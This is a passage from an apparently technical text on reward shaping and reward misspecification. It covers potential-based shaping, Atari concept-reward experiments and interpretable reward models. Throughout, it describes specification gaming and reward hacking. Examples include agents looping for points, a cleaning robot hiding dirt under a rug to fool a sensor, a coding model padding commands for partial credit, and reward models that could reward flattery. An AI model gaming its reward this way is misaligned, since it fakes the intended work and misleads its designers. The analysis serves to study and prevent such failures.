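Subtracting b from the reward for each floor the agent descends removes the upper limit on b, so any b above 1.30 works. Shuttling is then worth b × (1 + 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 − …), or about 1.47b, which is always less than climbing's 2.71b + 6.48.

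This version closely resembles potential-based shaping, since it also rewards going up and penalizes going down. They differ mainly at the top. With a potential of b per floor, potential-based shaping subtracts 2b on the last step, whereas the correction adds another b. That difference of 3b, discounted to 2.43b, accounts for most of the 2.71b that climbing gains. The rest comes from not discounting the potential of each new floor. The penalty for descending stops the loop, but letting the agent keep its bonus at the end changes the objective. The *Skiing* reward from Delfosse and colleagues also includes an undiscounted difference of this kind, the change in distance.

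A bonus without the guarantee can still be safe. Suppose the designer isn't sure whether the top floor gives 8 points or 13. At 13, climbing is already best, with a return of 0.81 × 13 = 10.53. A bonus of 1.5 raises that to 14.60, well above the returns for punching and shuttling, so the bonus does no harm if the top floor gives 13 and fixes the reward if it gives 8. But the designer can only know this by working out the returns for both cases, which requires having thought of shuttling.

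### Agents paid for progress

A missing penalty for moving away from the goal caused a well-known early failure. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they explain that they at first rewarded the agent for heading towards the goal but did not penalise it for heading away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

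Klassen illustrates the problem with a few states in a row. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If every step toward the goal earns an extra 3, a step forward and a step back give a total of 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent can gain reward forever by going back and forth. Adding a penalty of 3 for each backward step turns this gain of 1 into a loss of 2. According to Bahrpeyma, the bicycle's riding in circles prompted the 1999 theorem.

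A coding model can go wrong in the same way if it gets partial credit for activity. Suppose it earns 1 for a repair that passes the tests, plus 0.05 for each command it runs, up to 40 commands. A model that fixes the bug in five commands earns 1.25. One that runs 40 commands and fixes nothing earns 2, so training would teach the model to run commands whether or not they help. The designer meant the credit to guide the model, but at this size it changes the objective.

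*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a handbook based on training runs with one or a few graphics processors, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. It recommends giving partial credit when a model's reward is stuck at zero, then making the reward depend on correctness once the model starts to exploit it. A strict version of the correctness rule would give no reward for the 40 idle commands in the invented example. It would also give none to a model that had never fixed a bug and so needed partial credit, which may be why the order matters.

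Potential-based shaping is another solution. If the potential is 0.05 for each command run so far, the model receives extra reward as it runs commands and loses it when the attempt ends. Running needless commands then earns nothing overall, but the early reward can still encourage a model to try some commands at the start of training.

### When the agent is stuck

One objection is that this argument concerns optimal policies, and trained agents often aren't optimal. An agent may be punching because it has never reached the top floor. Guidance might then lead it to climb instead, even though guidance doesn't change the optimal policy.

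This is a good objection if the original reward already ranks climbing first. If the top floor gave 13 points, for example, climbing would be worth 10.53 and punching 10. An untrained agent would still get 1 point for its first punch and nothing for its first two climbs, so it could easily settle for punching. With the potentials from the earlier table, the first climb immediately gives 4.5 points. That may be enough to get the agent up the stairs, and the ranking of the two policies stays the same.

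In Çağatan and Zhao's text version of the boat race, proper laps earned slightly more reward than loops, but the trained models never tried a proper lap. Extra reward that only guided them might have been enough. In *CoastRunners*, circling earned more reward than racing, and guidance could not have changed that.

If reaching the top floor gives a reward of only 8, guidance may still make the agent climb for a while, perhaps even until training stops. But the agent would then be behaving correctly only because training failed to maximise the reward. With more exploration or a better algorithm, it would go back to punching.

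Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows why the effect of guidance can fade. Many agents learn Q-values, which estimate the return they can expect from each action in each state. An agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose Q-values start at the potential Φ instead of zero. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess that the agent revises with experience.

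The best first guess is the highest return that the agent can achieve from each state. In the version with 13 points at the top, this is 10.53 on the ground, 11.7 on the first floor and 13 on the second. With these numbers as potentials, the total reward is 0 for each step of the climb and 1 + 0.9 × 10.53 − 10.53 = −0.053 for a punch, so the agent can pick the right action by looking one step ahead. A designer who knew these values would already have solved the game, so Klassen suggests approximating them, and describes a grid world in which the potential was minus the estimated number of steps left to the goal, so that it rose as the agent got closer.

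With 8 points at the top, the ideal potential would lead the agent away from the top. An agent on the second floor gets 8 for taking the last step, but 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 for going back down two floors and punching for ever. Guidance that fits the original reward more closely therefore steers the agent more firmly to the wrong behaviour.

Before adding extra reward, a designer should check how the intended behaviour scores on the original reward. A person or a simple script can demonstrate the behaviour, and the designer can compare its discounted return with the trained agent's. If the demonstration scores higher, the agent needs guidance or more exploration. If it scores lower, the reward needs correcting. For *Kangaroo*, the designer would compare a full rescue with a long spell of punching, using the discount factor from training.

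Neither theorem shows how much guidance helps. Bahrpeyma notes that Wiewiora's result covers only agents that store their estimates in a table and choose actions by comparing estimates within a state. Neural networks can behave differently. Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to every potential made shaping work better, although in theory this should make no difference.

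### Guidance and correction in the same reward

A designer may need extra reward both to correct the objective and to guide the agent. Raising the prize for reaching the top from 8 to 13 corrects the three-floor game without creating a loop, but it does not help an agent that never gets there. Potential-based shaping can guide such an agent toward the top without changing the corrected ranking.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, combines them in this way. A simulated robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. It is supposed to vacuum up the dirt, one unit at a time, and carry it to a bin. The reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty, so covering dirt with a rug earns as much as picking it up. The full training reward has three parts:

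- the change in the sensor's count
- a potential-based term for getting closer to the next piece of dirt, or to the bin when the robot is carrying some
- a penalty of 2 for covering dirt, and for still holding dirt when the episode ends

The second part is guidance, and the third is the correction. Osei chose the potential-based form for the guidance so that helping the agent find dirt would not add a second error to a reward that already had one.

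The robot trained without the penalty delivered nothing and covered two of the dirty cells, even though its guidance pointed to the bin whenever it carried dirt. With the penalty, it covered none and delivered two of the four units. The theorem would predict this improvement, but the penalty was not the only difference between the robots. The corrected robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's performance slid back towards that of the uncorrected one. The penalty made delivery more attractive, but the robot apparently still needed help to learn it. Osei also used only one layout.

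In this small world, the penalty counts the sensor's mistakes exactly. Every unit of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view ends up in the bin, under a rug or in the robot's hands at the end, so

gain in sensor count = units delivered + penalised events

A correction can therefore have its own guarantee. If training allowed at most K penalised events per episode, the robot would deliver at least the sensor's gain minus K. Osei derives this bound but did not train a robot under such a limit. The bound also depends on knowing every way to fool the sensor, which is much harder outside a toy environment.

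The same sum casts some doubt on Osei's claim that the penalty eliminated the gaming. For the corrected robot, it is 3 = 2 + 1. Since the robot covered nothing, the 1 must be a unit that it picked up and never delivered, which is one of the two behaviours that the penalty targets. Discounting may be part of the reason. With Osei's γ of 0.95, the reward for picking up a unit on the tenth step is worth 0.63, while the penalty for still holding it on the fortieth is only 0.27. The robot therefore gains overall even if it never reaches the bin, though it would gain more by delivering the unit. The uncorrected robot's figures don't quite match either, since its final sensor count of 23 implies that three dirty cells disappeared from view, but the sum includes only two.

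The guidance may also contain a small error. Osei's episodes stop after 40 steps, wherever the robot is, and the description of the shaping term does not mention setting the potential to zero at that point. If the potential is not set to zero, the robot keeps some credit for ending close to its target. At the scale Osei used, finishing five cells closer would be worth about as much as picking up one more unit of dirt on the last step.

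## What happened when concept rewards were tried in Atari games

Atari games are much bigger than the grid that Osei's cleaning robot worked on, and their makers wrote the scoring for human players, not for training agents. In 2024, Delfosse and colleagues used SCoBots to run the first direct test of concept rewards on these games.

### Nine games and three kinds of agent

The researchers compared three kinds of agent on nine games. The first was an ordinary neural network that took four black-and-white frames as input. The second was a SCoBot with the full set of concepts and only the game's own reward. The third was a SCoBot with advice from a simulated expert. The researchers played the expert, pruning concepts in every game and adding a concept reward in some. They call these agents "guided" whether the added reward was guidance or a correction, so "advised" is a less confusing word.

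Each kind of agent trained three times, with different random seeds, for 20 million frames each time. The researchers tested the best version from each run on 20 episodes, for a total of 60 per kind of agent. A quarter of the time, the game repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, so an agent could not simply memorise a sequence of moves.

SCoBots got a nearly perfect list of the objects in each frame from a tool called OCAtari, so they did not have to find the objects themselves. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) later replaced this list with the output of learned detectors.

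To compare games with very different scoring, the researchers put scores on a human-normalised scale:

100 × (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Random play is then 0% and the average human score is 100%.

### Punching or climbing

The researchers used *Kangaroo* as their example of a misspecified reward. They recorded both the score and whether agents completed the level by reaching the joey (the baby kangaroo).

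| Agent | Average score | Spread | Did it complete the level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 790 | 281 | no |
| SCoBots without advice | 2,777 | 1,332 | far less often than with advice |
| SCoBots with advice | 4,050 | 218 | yes |

The average human score is 3,035, and random play scores 52. The unadvised SCoBots reached 91% on the human-normalised scale, close to the human average, but completed the level much less often than the advised ones.

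The score alone doesn't show whether the correction worked, because the increase from 2,777 to 4,050 could just as well have come from better punching. According to documentation from the Farama Foundation, which maintains the Atari environment, the final score depends on how much time is left and whom the player meets on the way, so a quick rescue and a long fight can produce the same total.

Delfosse and colleagues write that the ordinary networks got high scores without completing levels, but a score of 790 is only 25% on the human-normalised scale. They may have been thinking of their networks trained on an older version of the environment, which averaged 13,297. That version did not repeat actions at random, and the networks trained on clipped rewards. Clipping usually turns every gain into a 1, whatever its size, which makes frequent small gains like punches relatively more rewarding.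 The two versions therefore differ in what they train the agent to do, as well as in difficulty.

These scores make it hard to say what the extra reward did. If 13,297 points came from punching, then the game rewards the wrong behaviour most, and the agent needed a correction. But in the version that SCoBots played, the agents that climbed outscored the ones that mostly didn't. The extra reward may instead have guided agents upstairs sooner than 20 million frames of unaided practice would have.

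Reading the agent's individual decisions doesn't show which goal it is pursuing either. *Scobots Poster*, which presents the same experiments, includes one path through a *Kangaroo* agent's decision tree, where the agent punches because a monkey is less than 7 pixels away. The agent should punch at that moment whether it is collecting points or defending itself on the way up. Telling the two apart requires following the agent for a whole episode to see whether it goes upstairs.

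### What the *Kangaroo* reward pays for

The published code first works out which floor the kangaroo is on, from 0 at the top to 3 at the bottom. On each step it then gives

- 1 for every pixel moved to the right, on floors 1 and 3
- 1 for every pixel moved to the left, on floors 0 and 2
- 0.2 for every pixel climbed

and takes away the same amount for moving the opposite way. Delfosse and colleagues describe this as progress towards the joey, but the code doesn't use the joey's position, or the ladders'. It contains a zigzag route that the researchers already knew.

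Most of the reward is for walking. In JAXAtari, a re-implementation of the games, the kangaroo starts at x = 23 and can move between x = 16 and x = 144. Crossing a full floor earns up to 128, while climbing to the next floor, 48 pixels up, earns 9.6. If the original has the same dimensions, going from the start to the far end of the top floor earns at most about 534.

The code can be tested for guidance by writing Φ for the distance covered along the route, weighted in this way. As long as the agent goes up and down by the same ladders, the extra reward on each step is Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Potential-based shaping would be γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so the code differs from it by

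(1 − γ) · Φ(s′)

Since the agents trained with γ = 0.99, this is 1% of the progress made so far, added on every step. An agent near the end of the route gets up to 5.3 more per step than one at the start, on top of anything that shaping would give. The reward therefore has the form of a correction. It can make the top more attractive than the bottom if punching on the bottom floor earns less than about 5.3 points per step on average, which depends on how often a monkey comes within reach.

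This calculation assumes that the agent always loses the reward it has earned when it moves back, but there seems to be an exception. The code gives no reward at the start of an episode or after a step marked "last_crashed", which apparently means that the kangaroo has just lost a life. The agent is therefore not penalized for the jump back to the bottom, so it keeps the reward for the climb and can earn it again with its next life. By climbing, losing a life and climbing again, it could earn nearly twice as much extra reward as it would from one successful climb. The advised agents completed the level anyway, so either they never found this loophole or it wasn't worth using.

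The loops could be worse in a level with two ways between floors. Suppose an agent walks 100 pixels right along the bottom floor, climbs a ladder, walks 100 pixels left and comes down by another ladder. The rewards for the climb and the descent cancel, but each walk earns 100, so each lap earns 200 before discounting. The agent can't exploit this loop only if the level has no second way down.

### What pruning may have contributed

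The advised *Kangaroo* agents got a new reward, but they also lost ten of their 18 actions, including every one that combined a punch with a movement. This cut the share of actions that involve a punch from half to one in eight, so an untrained agent that picks actions at random will punch much less and walk more, whatever its reward.

Delfosse and colleagues compared agents that had both the new reward and the pruning with agents that had neither, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. Separating them would require an agent with only the new reward and another with only the pruning. Results from their other games suggest that pruning alone can have a large effect. They describe extra rewards only for *Kangaroo*, *Skiing* and *Pong*, so in the remaining six games the advice presumably consisted of pruning.

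| Game | SCoBots without advice | SCoBots with advice | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 5,080 | 5,043 | 8,503 |
| *Bowling* | 106.6 | 137.4 | 160.7 |
| *Boxing* | 97.1 | 69.0 | 4.3 |
| *Freeway* | 32.8 | 32.9 | 29.6 |
| *Seaquest* | 1,055 | 2,411 | 20,182 |
| *Tennis* | 2.4 | 0.0 | −8.3 |

The score in *Seaquest* more than doubled. In *Boxing*, the only game in which the expert removed the objects' previous positions, it fell by over a quarter, perhaps because the agent could no longer tell where its opponent was heading. The advised *Tennis* agents scored 0 in every run. That is well above the human average, but the agents may have been avoiding points altogether, which is another reason to interpret scores carefully.

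Because these effects are so large in both directions, pruning could account for much of the gain of about 1,270 points in *Kangaroo*. Level completion is better evidence that the reward helped, because having fewer punching actions would not by itself lead an agent along a zigzag route. The reward might still have failed without the pruning.

### The skier who stopped

In *Skiing*, the player loses between 3 and 7 points on every step as a time penalty. The game rewards passing through gates only at the bottom of the slope, with a large reward that depends on how many the skier went through. If a run takes 600 steps, a discount factor of 0.99 shrinks that reward to 0.24% of its value as seen from the start, so an agent will have trouble connecting it with a gate near the top.

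The ordinary networks and the unadvised SCoBots both averaged −23,004, worse than the −17,098 of random play. It is odd that such different agents have the same average and the same spread, 10,333. This could be a copying error, or both agents may have fallen into the same routines regardless of what was on the slope.

Delfosse and colleagues print two forms of their first concept reward for *Skiing*, which made the agent stop between the flags. One form uses the distances to the next two flags, and the other uses the change in those distances since the previous step. Like the formula for *Pong*, both lack the minus sign that a reward for closeness needs. Assuming the reward did favour closeness, both forms give the agent a reason to stop. Suppose one gate has flags at x = 60 and x = 92, the next has flags at x = 100 and x = 132, and the skier is at x = 76, in the middle of the first gate.

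| Where the skier is | Distance to the next two flags |
|---|---|
| just before the first gate | 16 + 16 = 32 |
| just after it | 24 + 56 = 80 |

When the skier goes through a gate, the next pair of flags becomes the target, so the total distance jumps from 32 to 80. If the reward is minus the distance, the skier loses 80 per step instead of 32 until it has steered across. If the reward is the reduction in distance, the skier loses 48 at once and can only earn it back later, when discounting has made it worth less. In either case, the agent avoids an immediate loss by not going through the gate, which is what the reward was supposed to encourage.

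Delfosse and colleagues then added a reward term for vertical speed. This is a better choice than it may look, because vertical speed summed over a run is the vertical distance travelled. Two skiers who reach the bottom get the same total before discounting, and neither can get more by circling or waiting. The speed term is therefore close to potential-based shaping with progress down the slope as the potential, although Delfosse and colleagues don't present it that way.

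With both terms, the advised agents averaged −6,530. Delfosse and colleagues write that the agents reached human scores, but the human average is −4,336, so the agents scored 83% on the human-normalised scale. That is still far above the unadvised agents' −46%. The researchers again combined pruning with the extra reward, but in this game the failed first attempt helps to isolate part of the reward's effect, because the agents no longer stopped after the speed term was added.

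Advised agents did much better on the game's own score, so agents in *Skiing* needed guidance, not a corrected objective. The first concept reward was meant to guide them, but it changed which behaviour earned the most, even in such a simple game. This is the risk that the theorem about potential-based shaping describes.

The failure is also evidence about concept rewards in general, since the researchers noticed the fault in this short, readable formula only after training an agent on it. Readability was more useful afterwards, when it helped them see which quantity was missing and add it in one line. The failure was also easy to notice because the skier stood still, whereas an agent that skipped one gate in ten to save time might have seemed successful.

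### The wrong paddle in *Pong*

The reward in *Pong* matches the aim of the game, which is to win points, but the agents learned a fragile way to earn it. Delfosse and colleagues discovered this when they read a SCoBots decision path and saw that the move depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. They then recorded 100,000 frames of random play, sampled every tenth one, and found a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be a more reliable guide to the ball's position than the ball itself.

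Scores in the normal game gave no sign of a problem. The ordinary networks averaged 16.4 points, the unadvised SCoBots 17.2 and the advised ones 17.5, all above the human average of 14.6. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but kept it playing, the ordinary networks and unadvised SCoBots fell to about the level of random play, as did agents trained with DQN, a different learning algorithm.

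The researchers had also made importance maps for the ordinary networks. These maps highlight the parts of the screen that affect an agent's choice. They showed that the networks seemed to be using the right objects, both paddles and the ball, but not how the networks used each one. A network may use the ball but still get most of its information from the opponent.

TU Darmstadt's *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts*, a web page about this research, reports that the networks also performed worse, and chose strange actions, against a lazier opponent that stops moving after it returns the ball. This test keeps all three objects visible, which matters because an agent that has always seen two paddles might play worse when one is hidden even if it mainly follows the ball. The simplest explanation for both results is that the agents were following the other paddle.

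The researchers measured one correction, which was to prune the opponent. After retraining, the agent could play both versions of the game. This is the trial's clearest result because the researchers tested the correction on a version in which the old behaviour fails.

The evidence for a concept reward in *Pong* is much weaker. Delfosse and colleagues claim that agents rewarded for staying level with the ball did not rely on the opponent, but they give no figures. They could have measured this by running those agents against the hidden opponent.

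The researchers did measure how quickly an agent comes across a reward early in training. To win a point, the agent usually has to hit the ball with the outer 3 pixels at either end of its paddle, which sends the ball off at a steep angle. Only 6 of 156 positions allow this, and the opponent still returns some of the steep shots, so the researchers estimated the chance of a winning shot at about 3%. An agent playing randomly needed about 2,230 steps to make a winning shot. With the extra reward, a beginning agent needed about 820, so winning shots became 2.7 times as frequent.

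This result is useful for guiding an agent, but an agent that scores its first points sooner may still learn to follow the opponent's paddle.

The reward may also slightly hinder the agent later in training. If it is based on the distance between the ball and the centre of the paddle, it is highest when the ball hits the middle. These hits produce flat shots that the opponent returns easily, while winning shots come from the edges. A small weight would limit this effect, and one could also reduce the weight to zero once the agent wins points regularly.

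The missing minus sign in this reward is probably a misprint, because the paper elsewhere calls the reward a punishment proportional to the distance, and because winning shots became more frequent.

### Advice from people who knew the answer

In all three games, the advice came from the researchers who had built the agents, and their publication checklist confirms that the work involved no human subjects. They knew the games, the list of concepts and the learning algorithm, and could look at as many failed agents as they liked. Even so, they needed two attempts to write the *Skiing* reward. Because the researchers had these advantages, the trials give little evidence of how well an outside expert would do, such as a ski instructor who knows what a good run looks like but has never heard of a discount factor.

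Delfosse and colleagues also wrote each correction after seeing what was wrong. They point out that adjusting a reward in response to unwanted behaviour is very common, and there is nothing improper about it, but it means they tested whether a concept reward can repair a known failure. Preventing an unknown failure is harder, because the designer has to guess which concepts will matter. A fairer test of prevention would be to have several people write rewards for games in which they had not yet seen an agent fail, and count how many of the rewards worked the first time.

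Only the *Pong* correction was tested on a changed game, while the advised agents in *Kangaroo* and *Skiing* were tested on the games they had trained on. This is a serious gap because the normal *Pong* score did not reveal the problem, and TU Darmstadt reports that object-centric agents also do poorly on simplified versions of other games.

A suitable test would be easy to design for *Kangaroo*. The reward assumes that the way up alternates between right and left, starting with right, and that floors are 48 pixels apart. JAXAtari has separate layout data for three levels, so a tester could start the agent on the second or third and see whether it still finds the joey. Mirroring the first level would be an even clearer test, because an agent that had learned to go to the ladders would turn left at the start, while one that had learned the zigzag would walk right, away from the ladder. A new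 agent trained on the mirrored level with the old reward code would be rewarded for the same mistake.

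## Learning the weights from human preferences

It is easy to get the weights of a concept reward wrong when setting them by hand. People find it easier to say which of two results they prefer, so developers can collect such comparisons and fit the weights to them. If people compare whole episodes, their choices also reflect how often each event occurs.

### From comparisons to weights

The usual tool is the preference formula behind ordinary reward models, which researchers call the Bradley-Terry model:

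P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

A concept reward r is the weighted sum Σ w_k · c_k, where c_k is the answer's score on concept k and w_k is the weight learned for that concept in training.

Suppose there are two concepts, and the weights are currently 2 for correctness and 0.5 for flattery.

| | Correctness | Flattery | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.8 + 0.1 = 1.9 |
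| Answer B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6 |

The difference is 0.3, so the model gives A a probability of σ(0.3) = 0.57. When a person picks A, training changes each weight by the product of the step size, (1 − 0.57), and A's score minus B's score on that concept. With a step size of 1, the weight on correctness rises by 0.43 × 0.3 = 0.13 and the weight on flattery falls by 0.43 × 0.6 = 0.26. The new weights, 2.13 and 0.24, raise A's probability to 0.62.

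After many comparisons, the weight on flattery will be negative if the judges dislike flattery and positive if they enjoy it. A designer can see a positive weight and change it. An ordinary reward model may also have learned to reward flattery, but it has no single number the designer can change to correct this.

Comparisons can't separate the effects of two concepts that always vary together. If the preferred answer in every pair is 0.1 more correct and also 0.1 longer, then weights of 2 on correctness and 0 on length fit the data exactly as well as 0 on correctness and 2 on length. A language model trained on the second set would learn to pad its answers. As in *CoinRun*, the remedy is to add cases that separate the two concepts, in this case pairs where the correct answer is shorter.

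### Buying only the useful concept labels

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, put a concept bottleneck inside a reward model and call the result CB-RM. It has two stages:

- One small network reads the prompt and an answer, and scores the answer on ten concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability.
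- Another reads only the prompt and gives each concept a weight.

The reward is a weighted sum of the ten scores, and the weights depend on the prompt but not on the answer. Correctness can therefore get more weight for a question about medicine than for a request for a poem. The answer affects the reward only through its ten scores. But a designer can no longer check a single list of weights, since the weights approved for one prompt may not be the ones used for the next.

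Training needs concept labels as well as preferences. Each label records which of two answers does better on one concept, so labelling everything would take ten extra judgements for every pair. CB-RM instead collects labels in batches and retrains after each batch. It may collect an honesty label for a pair of answers without ever collecting a readability label for that pair.

To choose the labels, it estimates how much each would teach the model. The measure is called expected information gain:

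gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for an even guess and 0 for certainty. The averages run over the different versions of the model that are still plausible given the data so far. Here is an example with two such versions:

| Question | Version 1 says A | Version 2 says A | H of the average | Average H | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
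| Which answer is more honest? | 95% | 5% | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Which answer is more readable? | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average prediction is 50% for both questions, but only the label for honesty will help to choose between the versions, because it will count heavily against one of them. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) use the same measure to decide which pairs people should compare. Laguna and colleagues apply it to concept labels. They print the two terms in the opposite order, which would select the least useful labels, but their results suggest this is a misprint.

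In five runs, labels chosen by information gain improved the accuracy of the concept scores faster than labels chosen at random. A rule that combined a concept's influence on the reward with its uncertainty came second. Choosing the most uncertain concept scores did not help much, perhaps because some are uncertain for the same reason as readability in the example. Laguna and colleagues present these results as curves, without stating an accuracy or the number of labels saved, so it is hard to say how much money the method would save.

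The model predicted preferences about equally well whichever rule chose the labels. That is reassuring about cost, but it also means that a reward model can predict preferences just as well with less accurate concept scores. A score named "honesty" may then also reflect other features that help predict the choice, and a designer who raises its weight will reward those features too.

The trial was also easier than real use would be. GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, and Laguna and colleagues computed each preference as a linear combination of the same ten concepts. The simulated preferences therefore depended only on concepts in the bottleneck, while a person's would probably depend on other things too.

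The benefit of extra labels nearly disappeared when the researchers replaced the Llama 2 model that encodes the text with Llama 3. They suspect leakage, because Llama 3 came out after the public dataset they used and may have been trained on it. A stronger model may also already represent concepts like correctness well enough to need few labels. Either way, the savings may be small with current models. The researchers also didn't train a language model on the CB-RM reward, so they tested only how well it predicts choices.

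### Finding features first and naming them afterwards

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid concept labels altogether. Their reward model, SARM, gets its concepts from a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations halfway through a Llama 3 model. For the 8-billion-parameter version, this gives about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active for any one answer. Zhang and colleagues then discard the later layers and compute the reward directly from the features:

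r = Σ z_i · w_i

where z_i is how strongly feature i is active and w_i is its weight. They fit the weights to about 80,000 comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula. The layers below the autoencoder continue to train at the same time, which can change what makes a feature active, so the features need names after this training, not before. GPT-4o names each one by reading texts that activate it.

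Some of the names may not describe their features accurately. One feature with a positive weight is called "ethical considerations", but one of its three example texts is a stock offer to answer further questions. Raising its weight to make the model more ethical might instead make the model produce more of these offers. Another feature, called "derogatory and offensive", is active on a mild joke about tourists in a bar. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder is not guaranteed to find the concepts people want.

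A person can change how SARM scores answers by multiplying one feature's weight by a constant. If a feature has a weight of 0.2 and is active at strength 3, it adds 0.6 to the score. Multiplying the weight by 4 raises this to 2.4. An answer that doesn't activate the feature keeps the same score.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on the feature most closely associated with safe answers in one dataset and measured the effect on another. The scores of good answers to safety questions rose clearly, while the scores of all other answers, including bad answers to those questions, stayed largely the same. This result follows partly from the formula, since an inactive feature can't affect a score. The experiment also showed that this feature was rarely active where it shouldn't be, or at least not often enough to move the overall distribution. A few hundred badly affected answers could be invisible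 in a plot of that distribution. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether the edited model ranked answers more accurately than before.

They did not train a policy on the edited reward. The edit changed what the reward model prefers, but this leaves open whether it would make a language model behave more safely. Training pushes a policy toward answers that score highly, and a larger weight raises the score of any text that activates the feature, including text that isn't safe.

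The readable design doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, the largest SARM scored 73.6, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1 and 71.8 for a conventional reward model built on Llama 8B. The conventional model did better on the safety questions, scoring 94.2 to SARM's 91.3. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the autoencoder's encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the overall score fell to 68.4, so the features help, but much of the accuracy doesn't depend on them.

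*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) leaves the language model unchanged and measures how far its activations point along 256 directions from a sparse autoencoder. Half of the directions come from features more often active on preferred answers, and half from features more often active on rejected ones. A small network turns the 256 numbers into a score, which requires less than 1% of the usual trainable parameters. On three test sets, it picked the better answer 94.4%, 90.2% and 93.6% of the time. Random directions, which have no particular meaning, did nearly as well, at 93.0%, 88.0% and 90.7%.

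SparseRM is also harder to edit than SARM, because its small network can combine the directions in ways that can't be read from any single weight. Liu and colleagues used SparseRM to discard doubtful comparisons before training policies with DPO. With a 9-billion-parameter model, accuracy on one safety test was 78.1% without a filter, 78.7% with a filter that used the full activations, and 79.9% with SparseRM. But they didn't edit the reward, so these gains aren't evidence about corrections. *SteerRM* (2026) comes closer to a correction, because it suppresses features related to formatting in existing reward models without retraining them.

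### What a feature's share of the score explains

Readers of a weight list or a list of active features can easily conclude that the largest contribution is the cause of the score. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, tested this kind of inference on two reward models with 8 billion parameters each. Skywork is a conventional model, while ArmoRM combines scores on 19 objectives with weights that depend on the prompt, much as CB-RM does.

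A reward model of this kind passes text through 32 layers, each with two components that add to a running total. The score is a weighted sum of the final total, so each of the 64 components has an attribution, the exact amount it added to the score. To measure a component's causal effect, Nadaf replaced its activations on the preferred answer with its activations on the rejected answer and recalculated the score.

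The two measures did not agree. Their average rank correlation was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM, where 1 would mean that they put the components in the same order. In one Skywork example, a component in the last layer had the largest attribution, 5.60, but replacing it had almost no effect on the score, while replacing a component in the first layer changed the score by 30.31. Nadaf explains that other components can make up for a late one, whereas everything later depends on the early layers.

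These averages come from only three pairs of answers per model, and Nadaf did not test sparse autoencoder features. The result also applies only partly to SARM. SARM's last step is a plain sum, so removing a feature there changes the score by exactly its contribution, z · w. A person can therefore calculate exactly how editing a weight changes the score. But the contribution doesn't show why the feature was active, which depends on all the layers below. If "ethical considerations" contributes most to an answer's score, the answer's treatment of privacy or its closing sentence could have activated the feature.

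Nadaf also asks whether edits to a reward model carry over to a policy trained on it, and leaves this for future experiments. Small changes in wording may also affect a reward model's score. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studies how a reward model's preferences change when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning, and notes that earlier work with sparse autoencoders, including SARM, doesn't address this.

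### The missing concept

Neither better labels nor better attributions help if the list of concepts lacks the one that matters. Any true reward can be written as

r_true = r_proxy + g

where g is whatever correction the proxy needs. If a designer builds the correction from concepts, it can equal g only if g is a function of those concepts.

Osei's cleaning robot, for example, could earn the same reward for covering dirt with a rug as for picking it up. Suppose there is one unit of dirt, the episode can end in two states, and the only available concept is the amount of visible dirt.

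| Final state | Visible dirt | Proxy reward | True reward | Correction needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dirt in the bin | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| dirt under the rug | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The concept has the same value in both states, so any correction computed from it changes both rewards equally and leaves the states tied. Even if people choose the bin every time, the Bradley-Terry formula will still give that choice a probability of σ(0) = 0.5, whatever the weight and however many comparisons they make. Adding a new concept, "dirt under the rug", with a weight of −1 solves the problem.

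The corrected reward can differ from the true one as long as it makes the right behaviour best, so a concept that usually accompanies the missing one may be enough. If the rug is always in the same corner, a penalty for finishing in that corner would discourage the robot from using the rug, but the penalty would stop working as soon as somebody moved it.

Fitting weights to preferences can produce such substitutes unintentionally. For example, flattery is not among CB-RM's ten concepts. If judges disliked flattery and flattering answers tended to be long, training could put a negative weight on verbosity. The model would predict most choices correctly, and its weights would look reasonable, but a language model trained on the reward could learn to flatter in fewer words. One warning sign would be a group of comparisons on which people agree but the model's prediction stays near 50%.

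Robotics researchers took up the problem some years before these reward models. Bobu and Tomlin (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, consider a robot arm that a person corrects during a task. The arm normally adjusts the weights of the features it knows. If those features can't explain the correction, it asks the person to teach it a new one. Suppose the missing feature is closeness to a laptop. The person guides the arm along several paths that start right above the laptop and lead away from it. The arm learns a function of its raw state that decreases along each path, then adds it to the reward as another feature.

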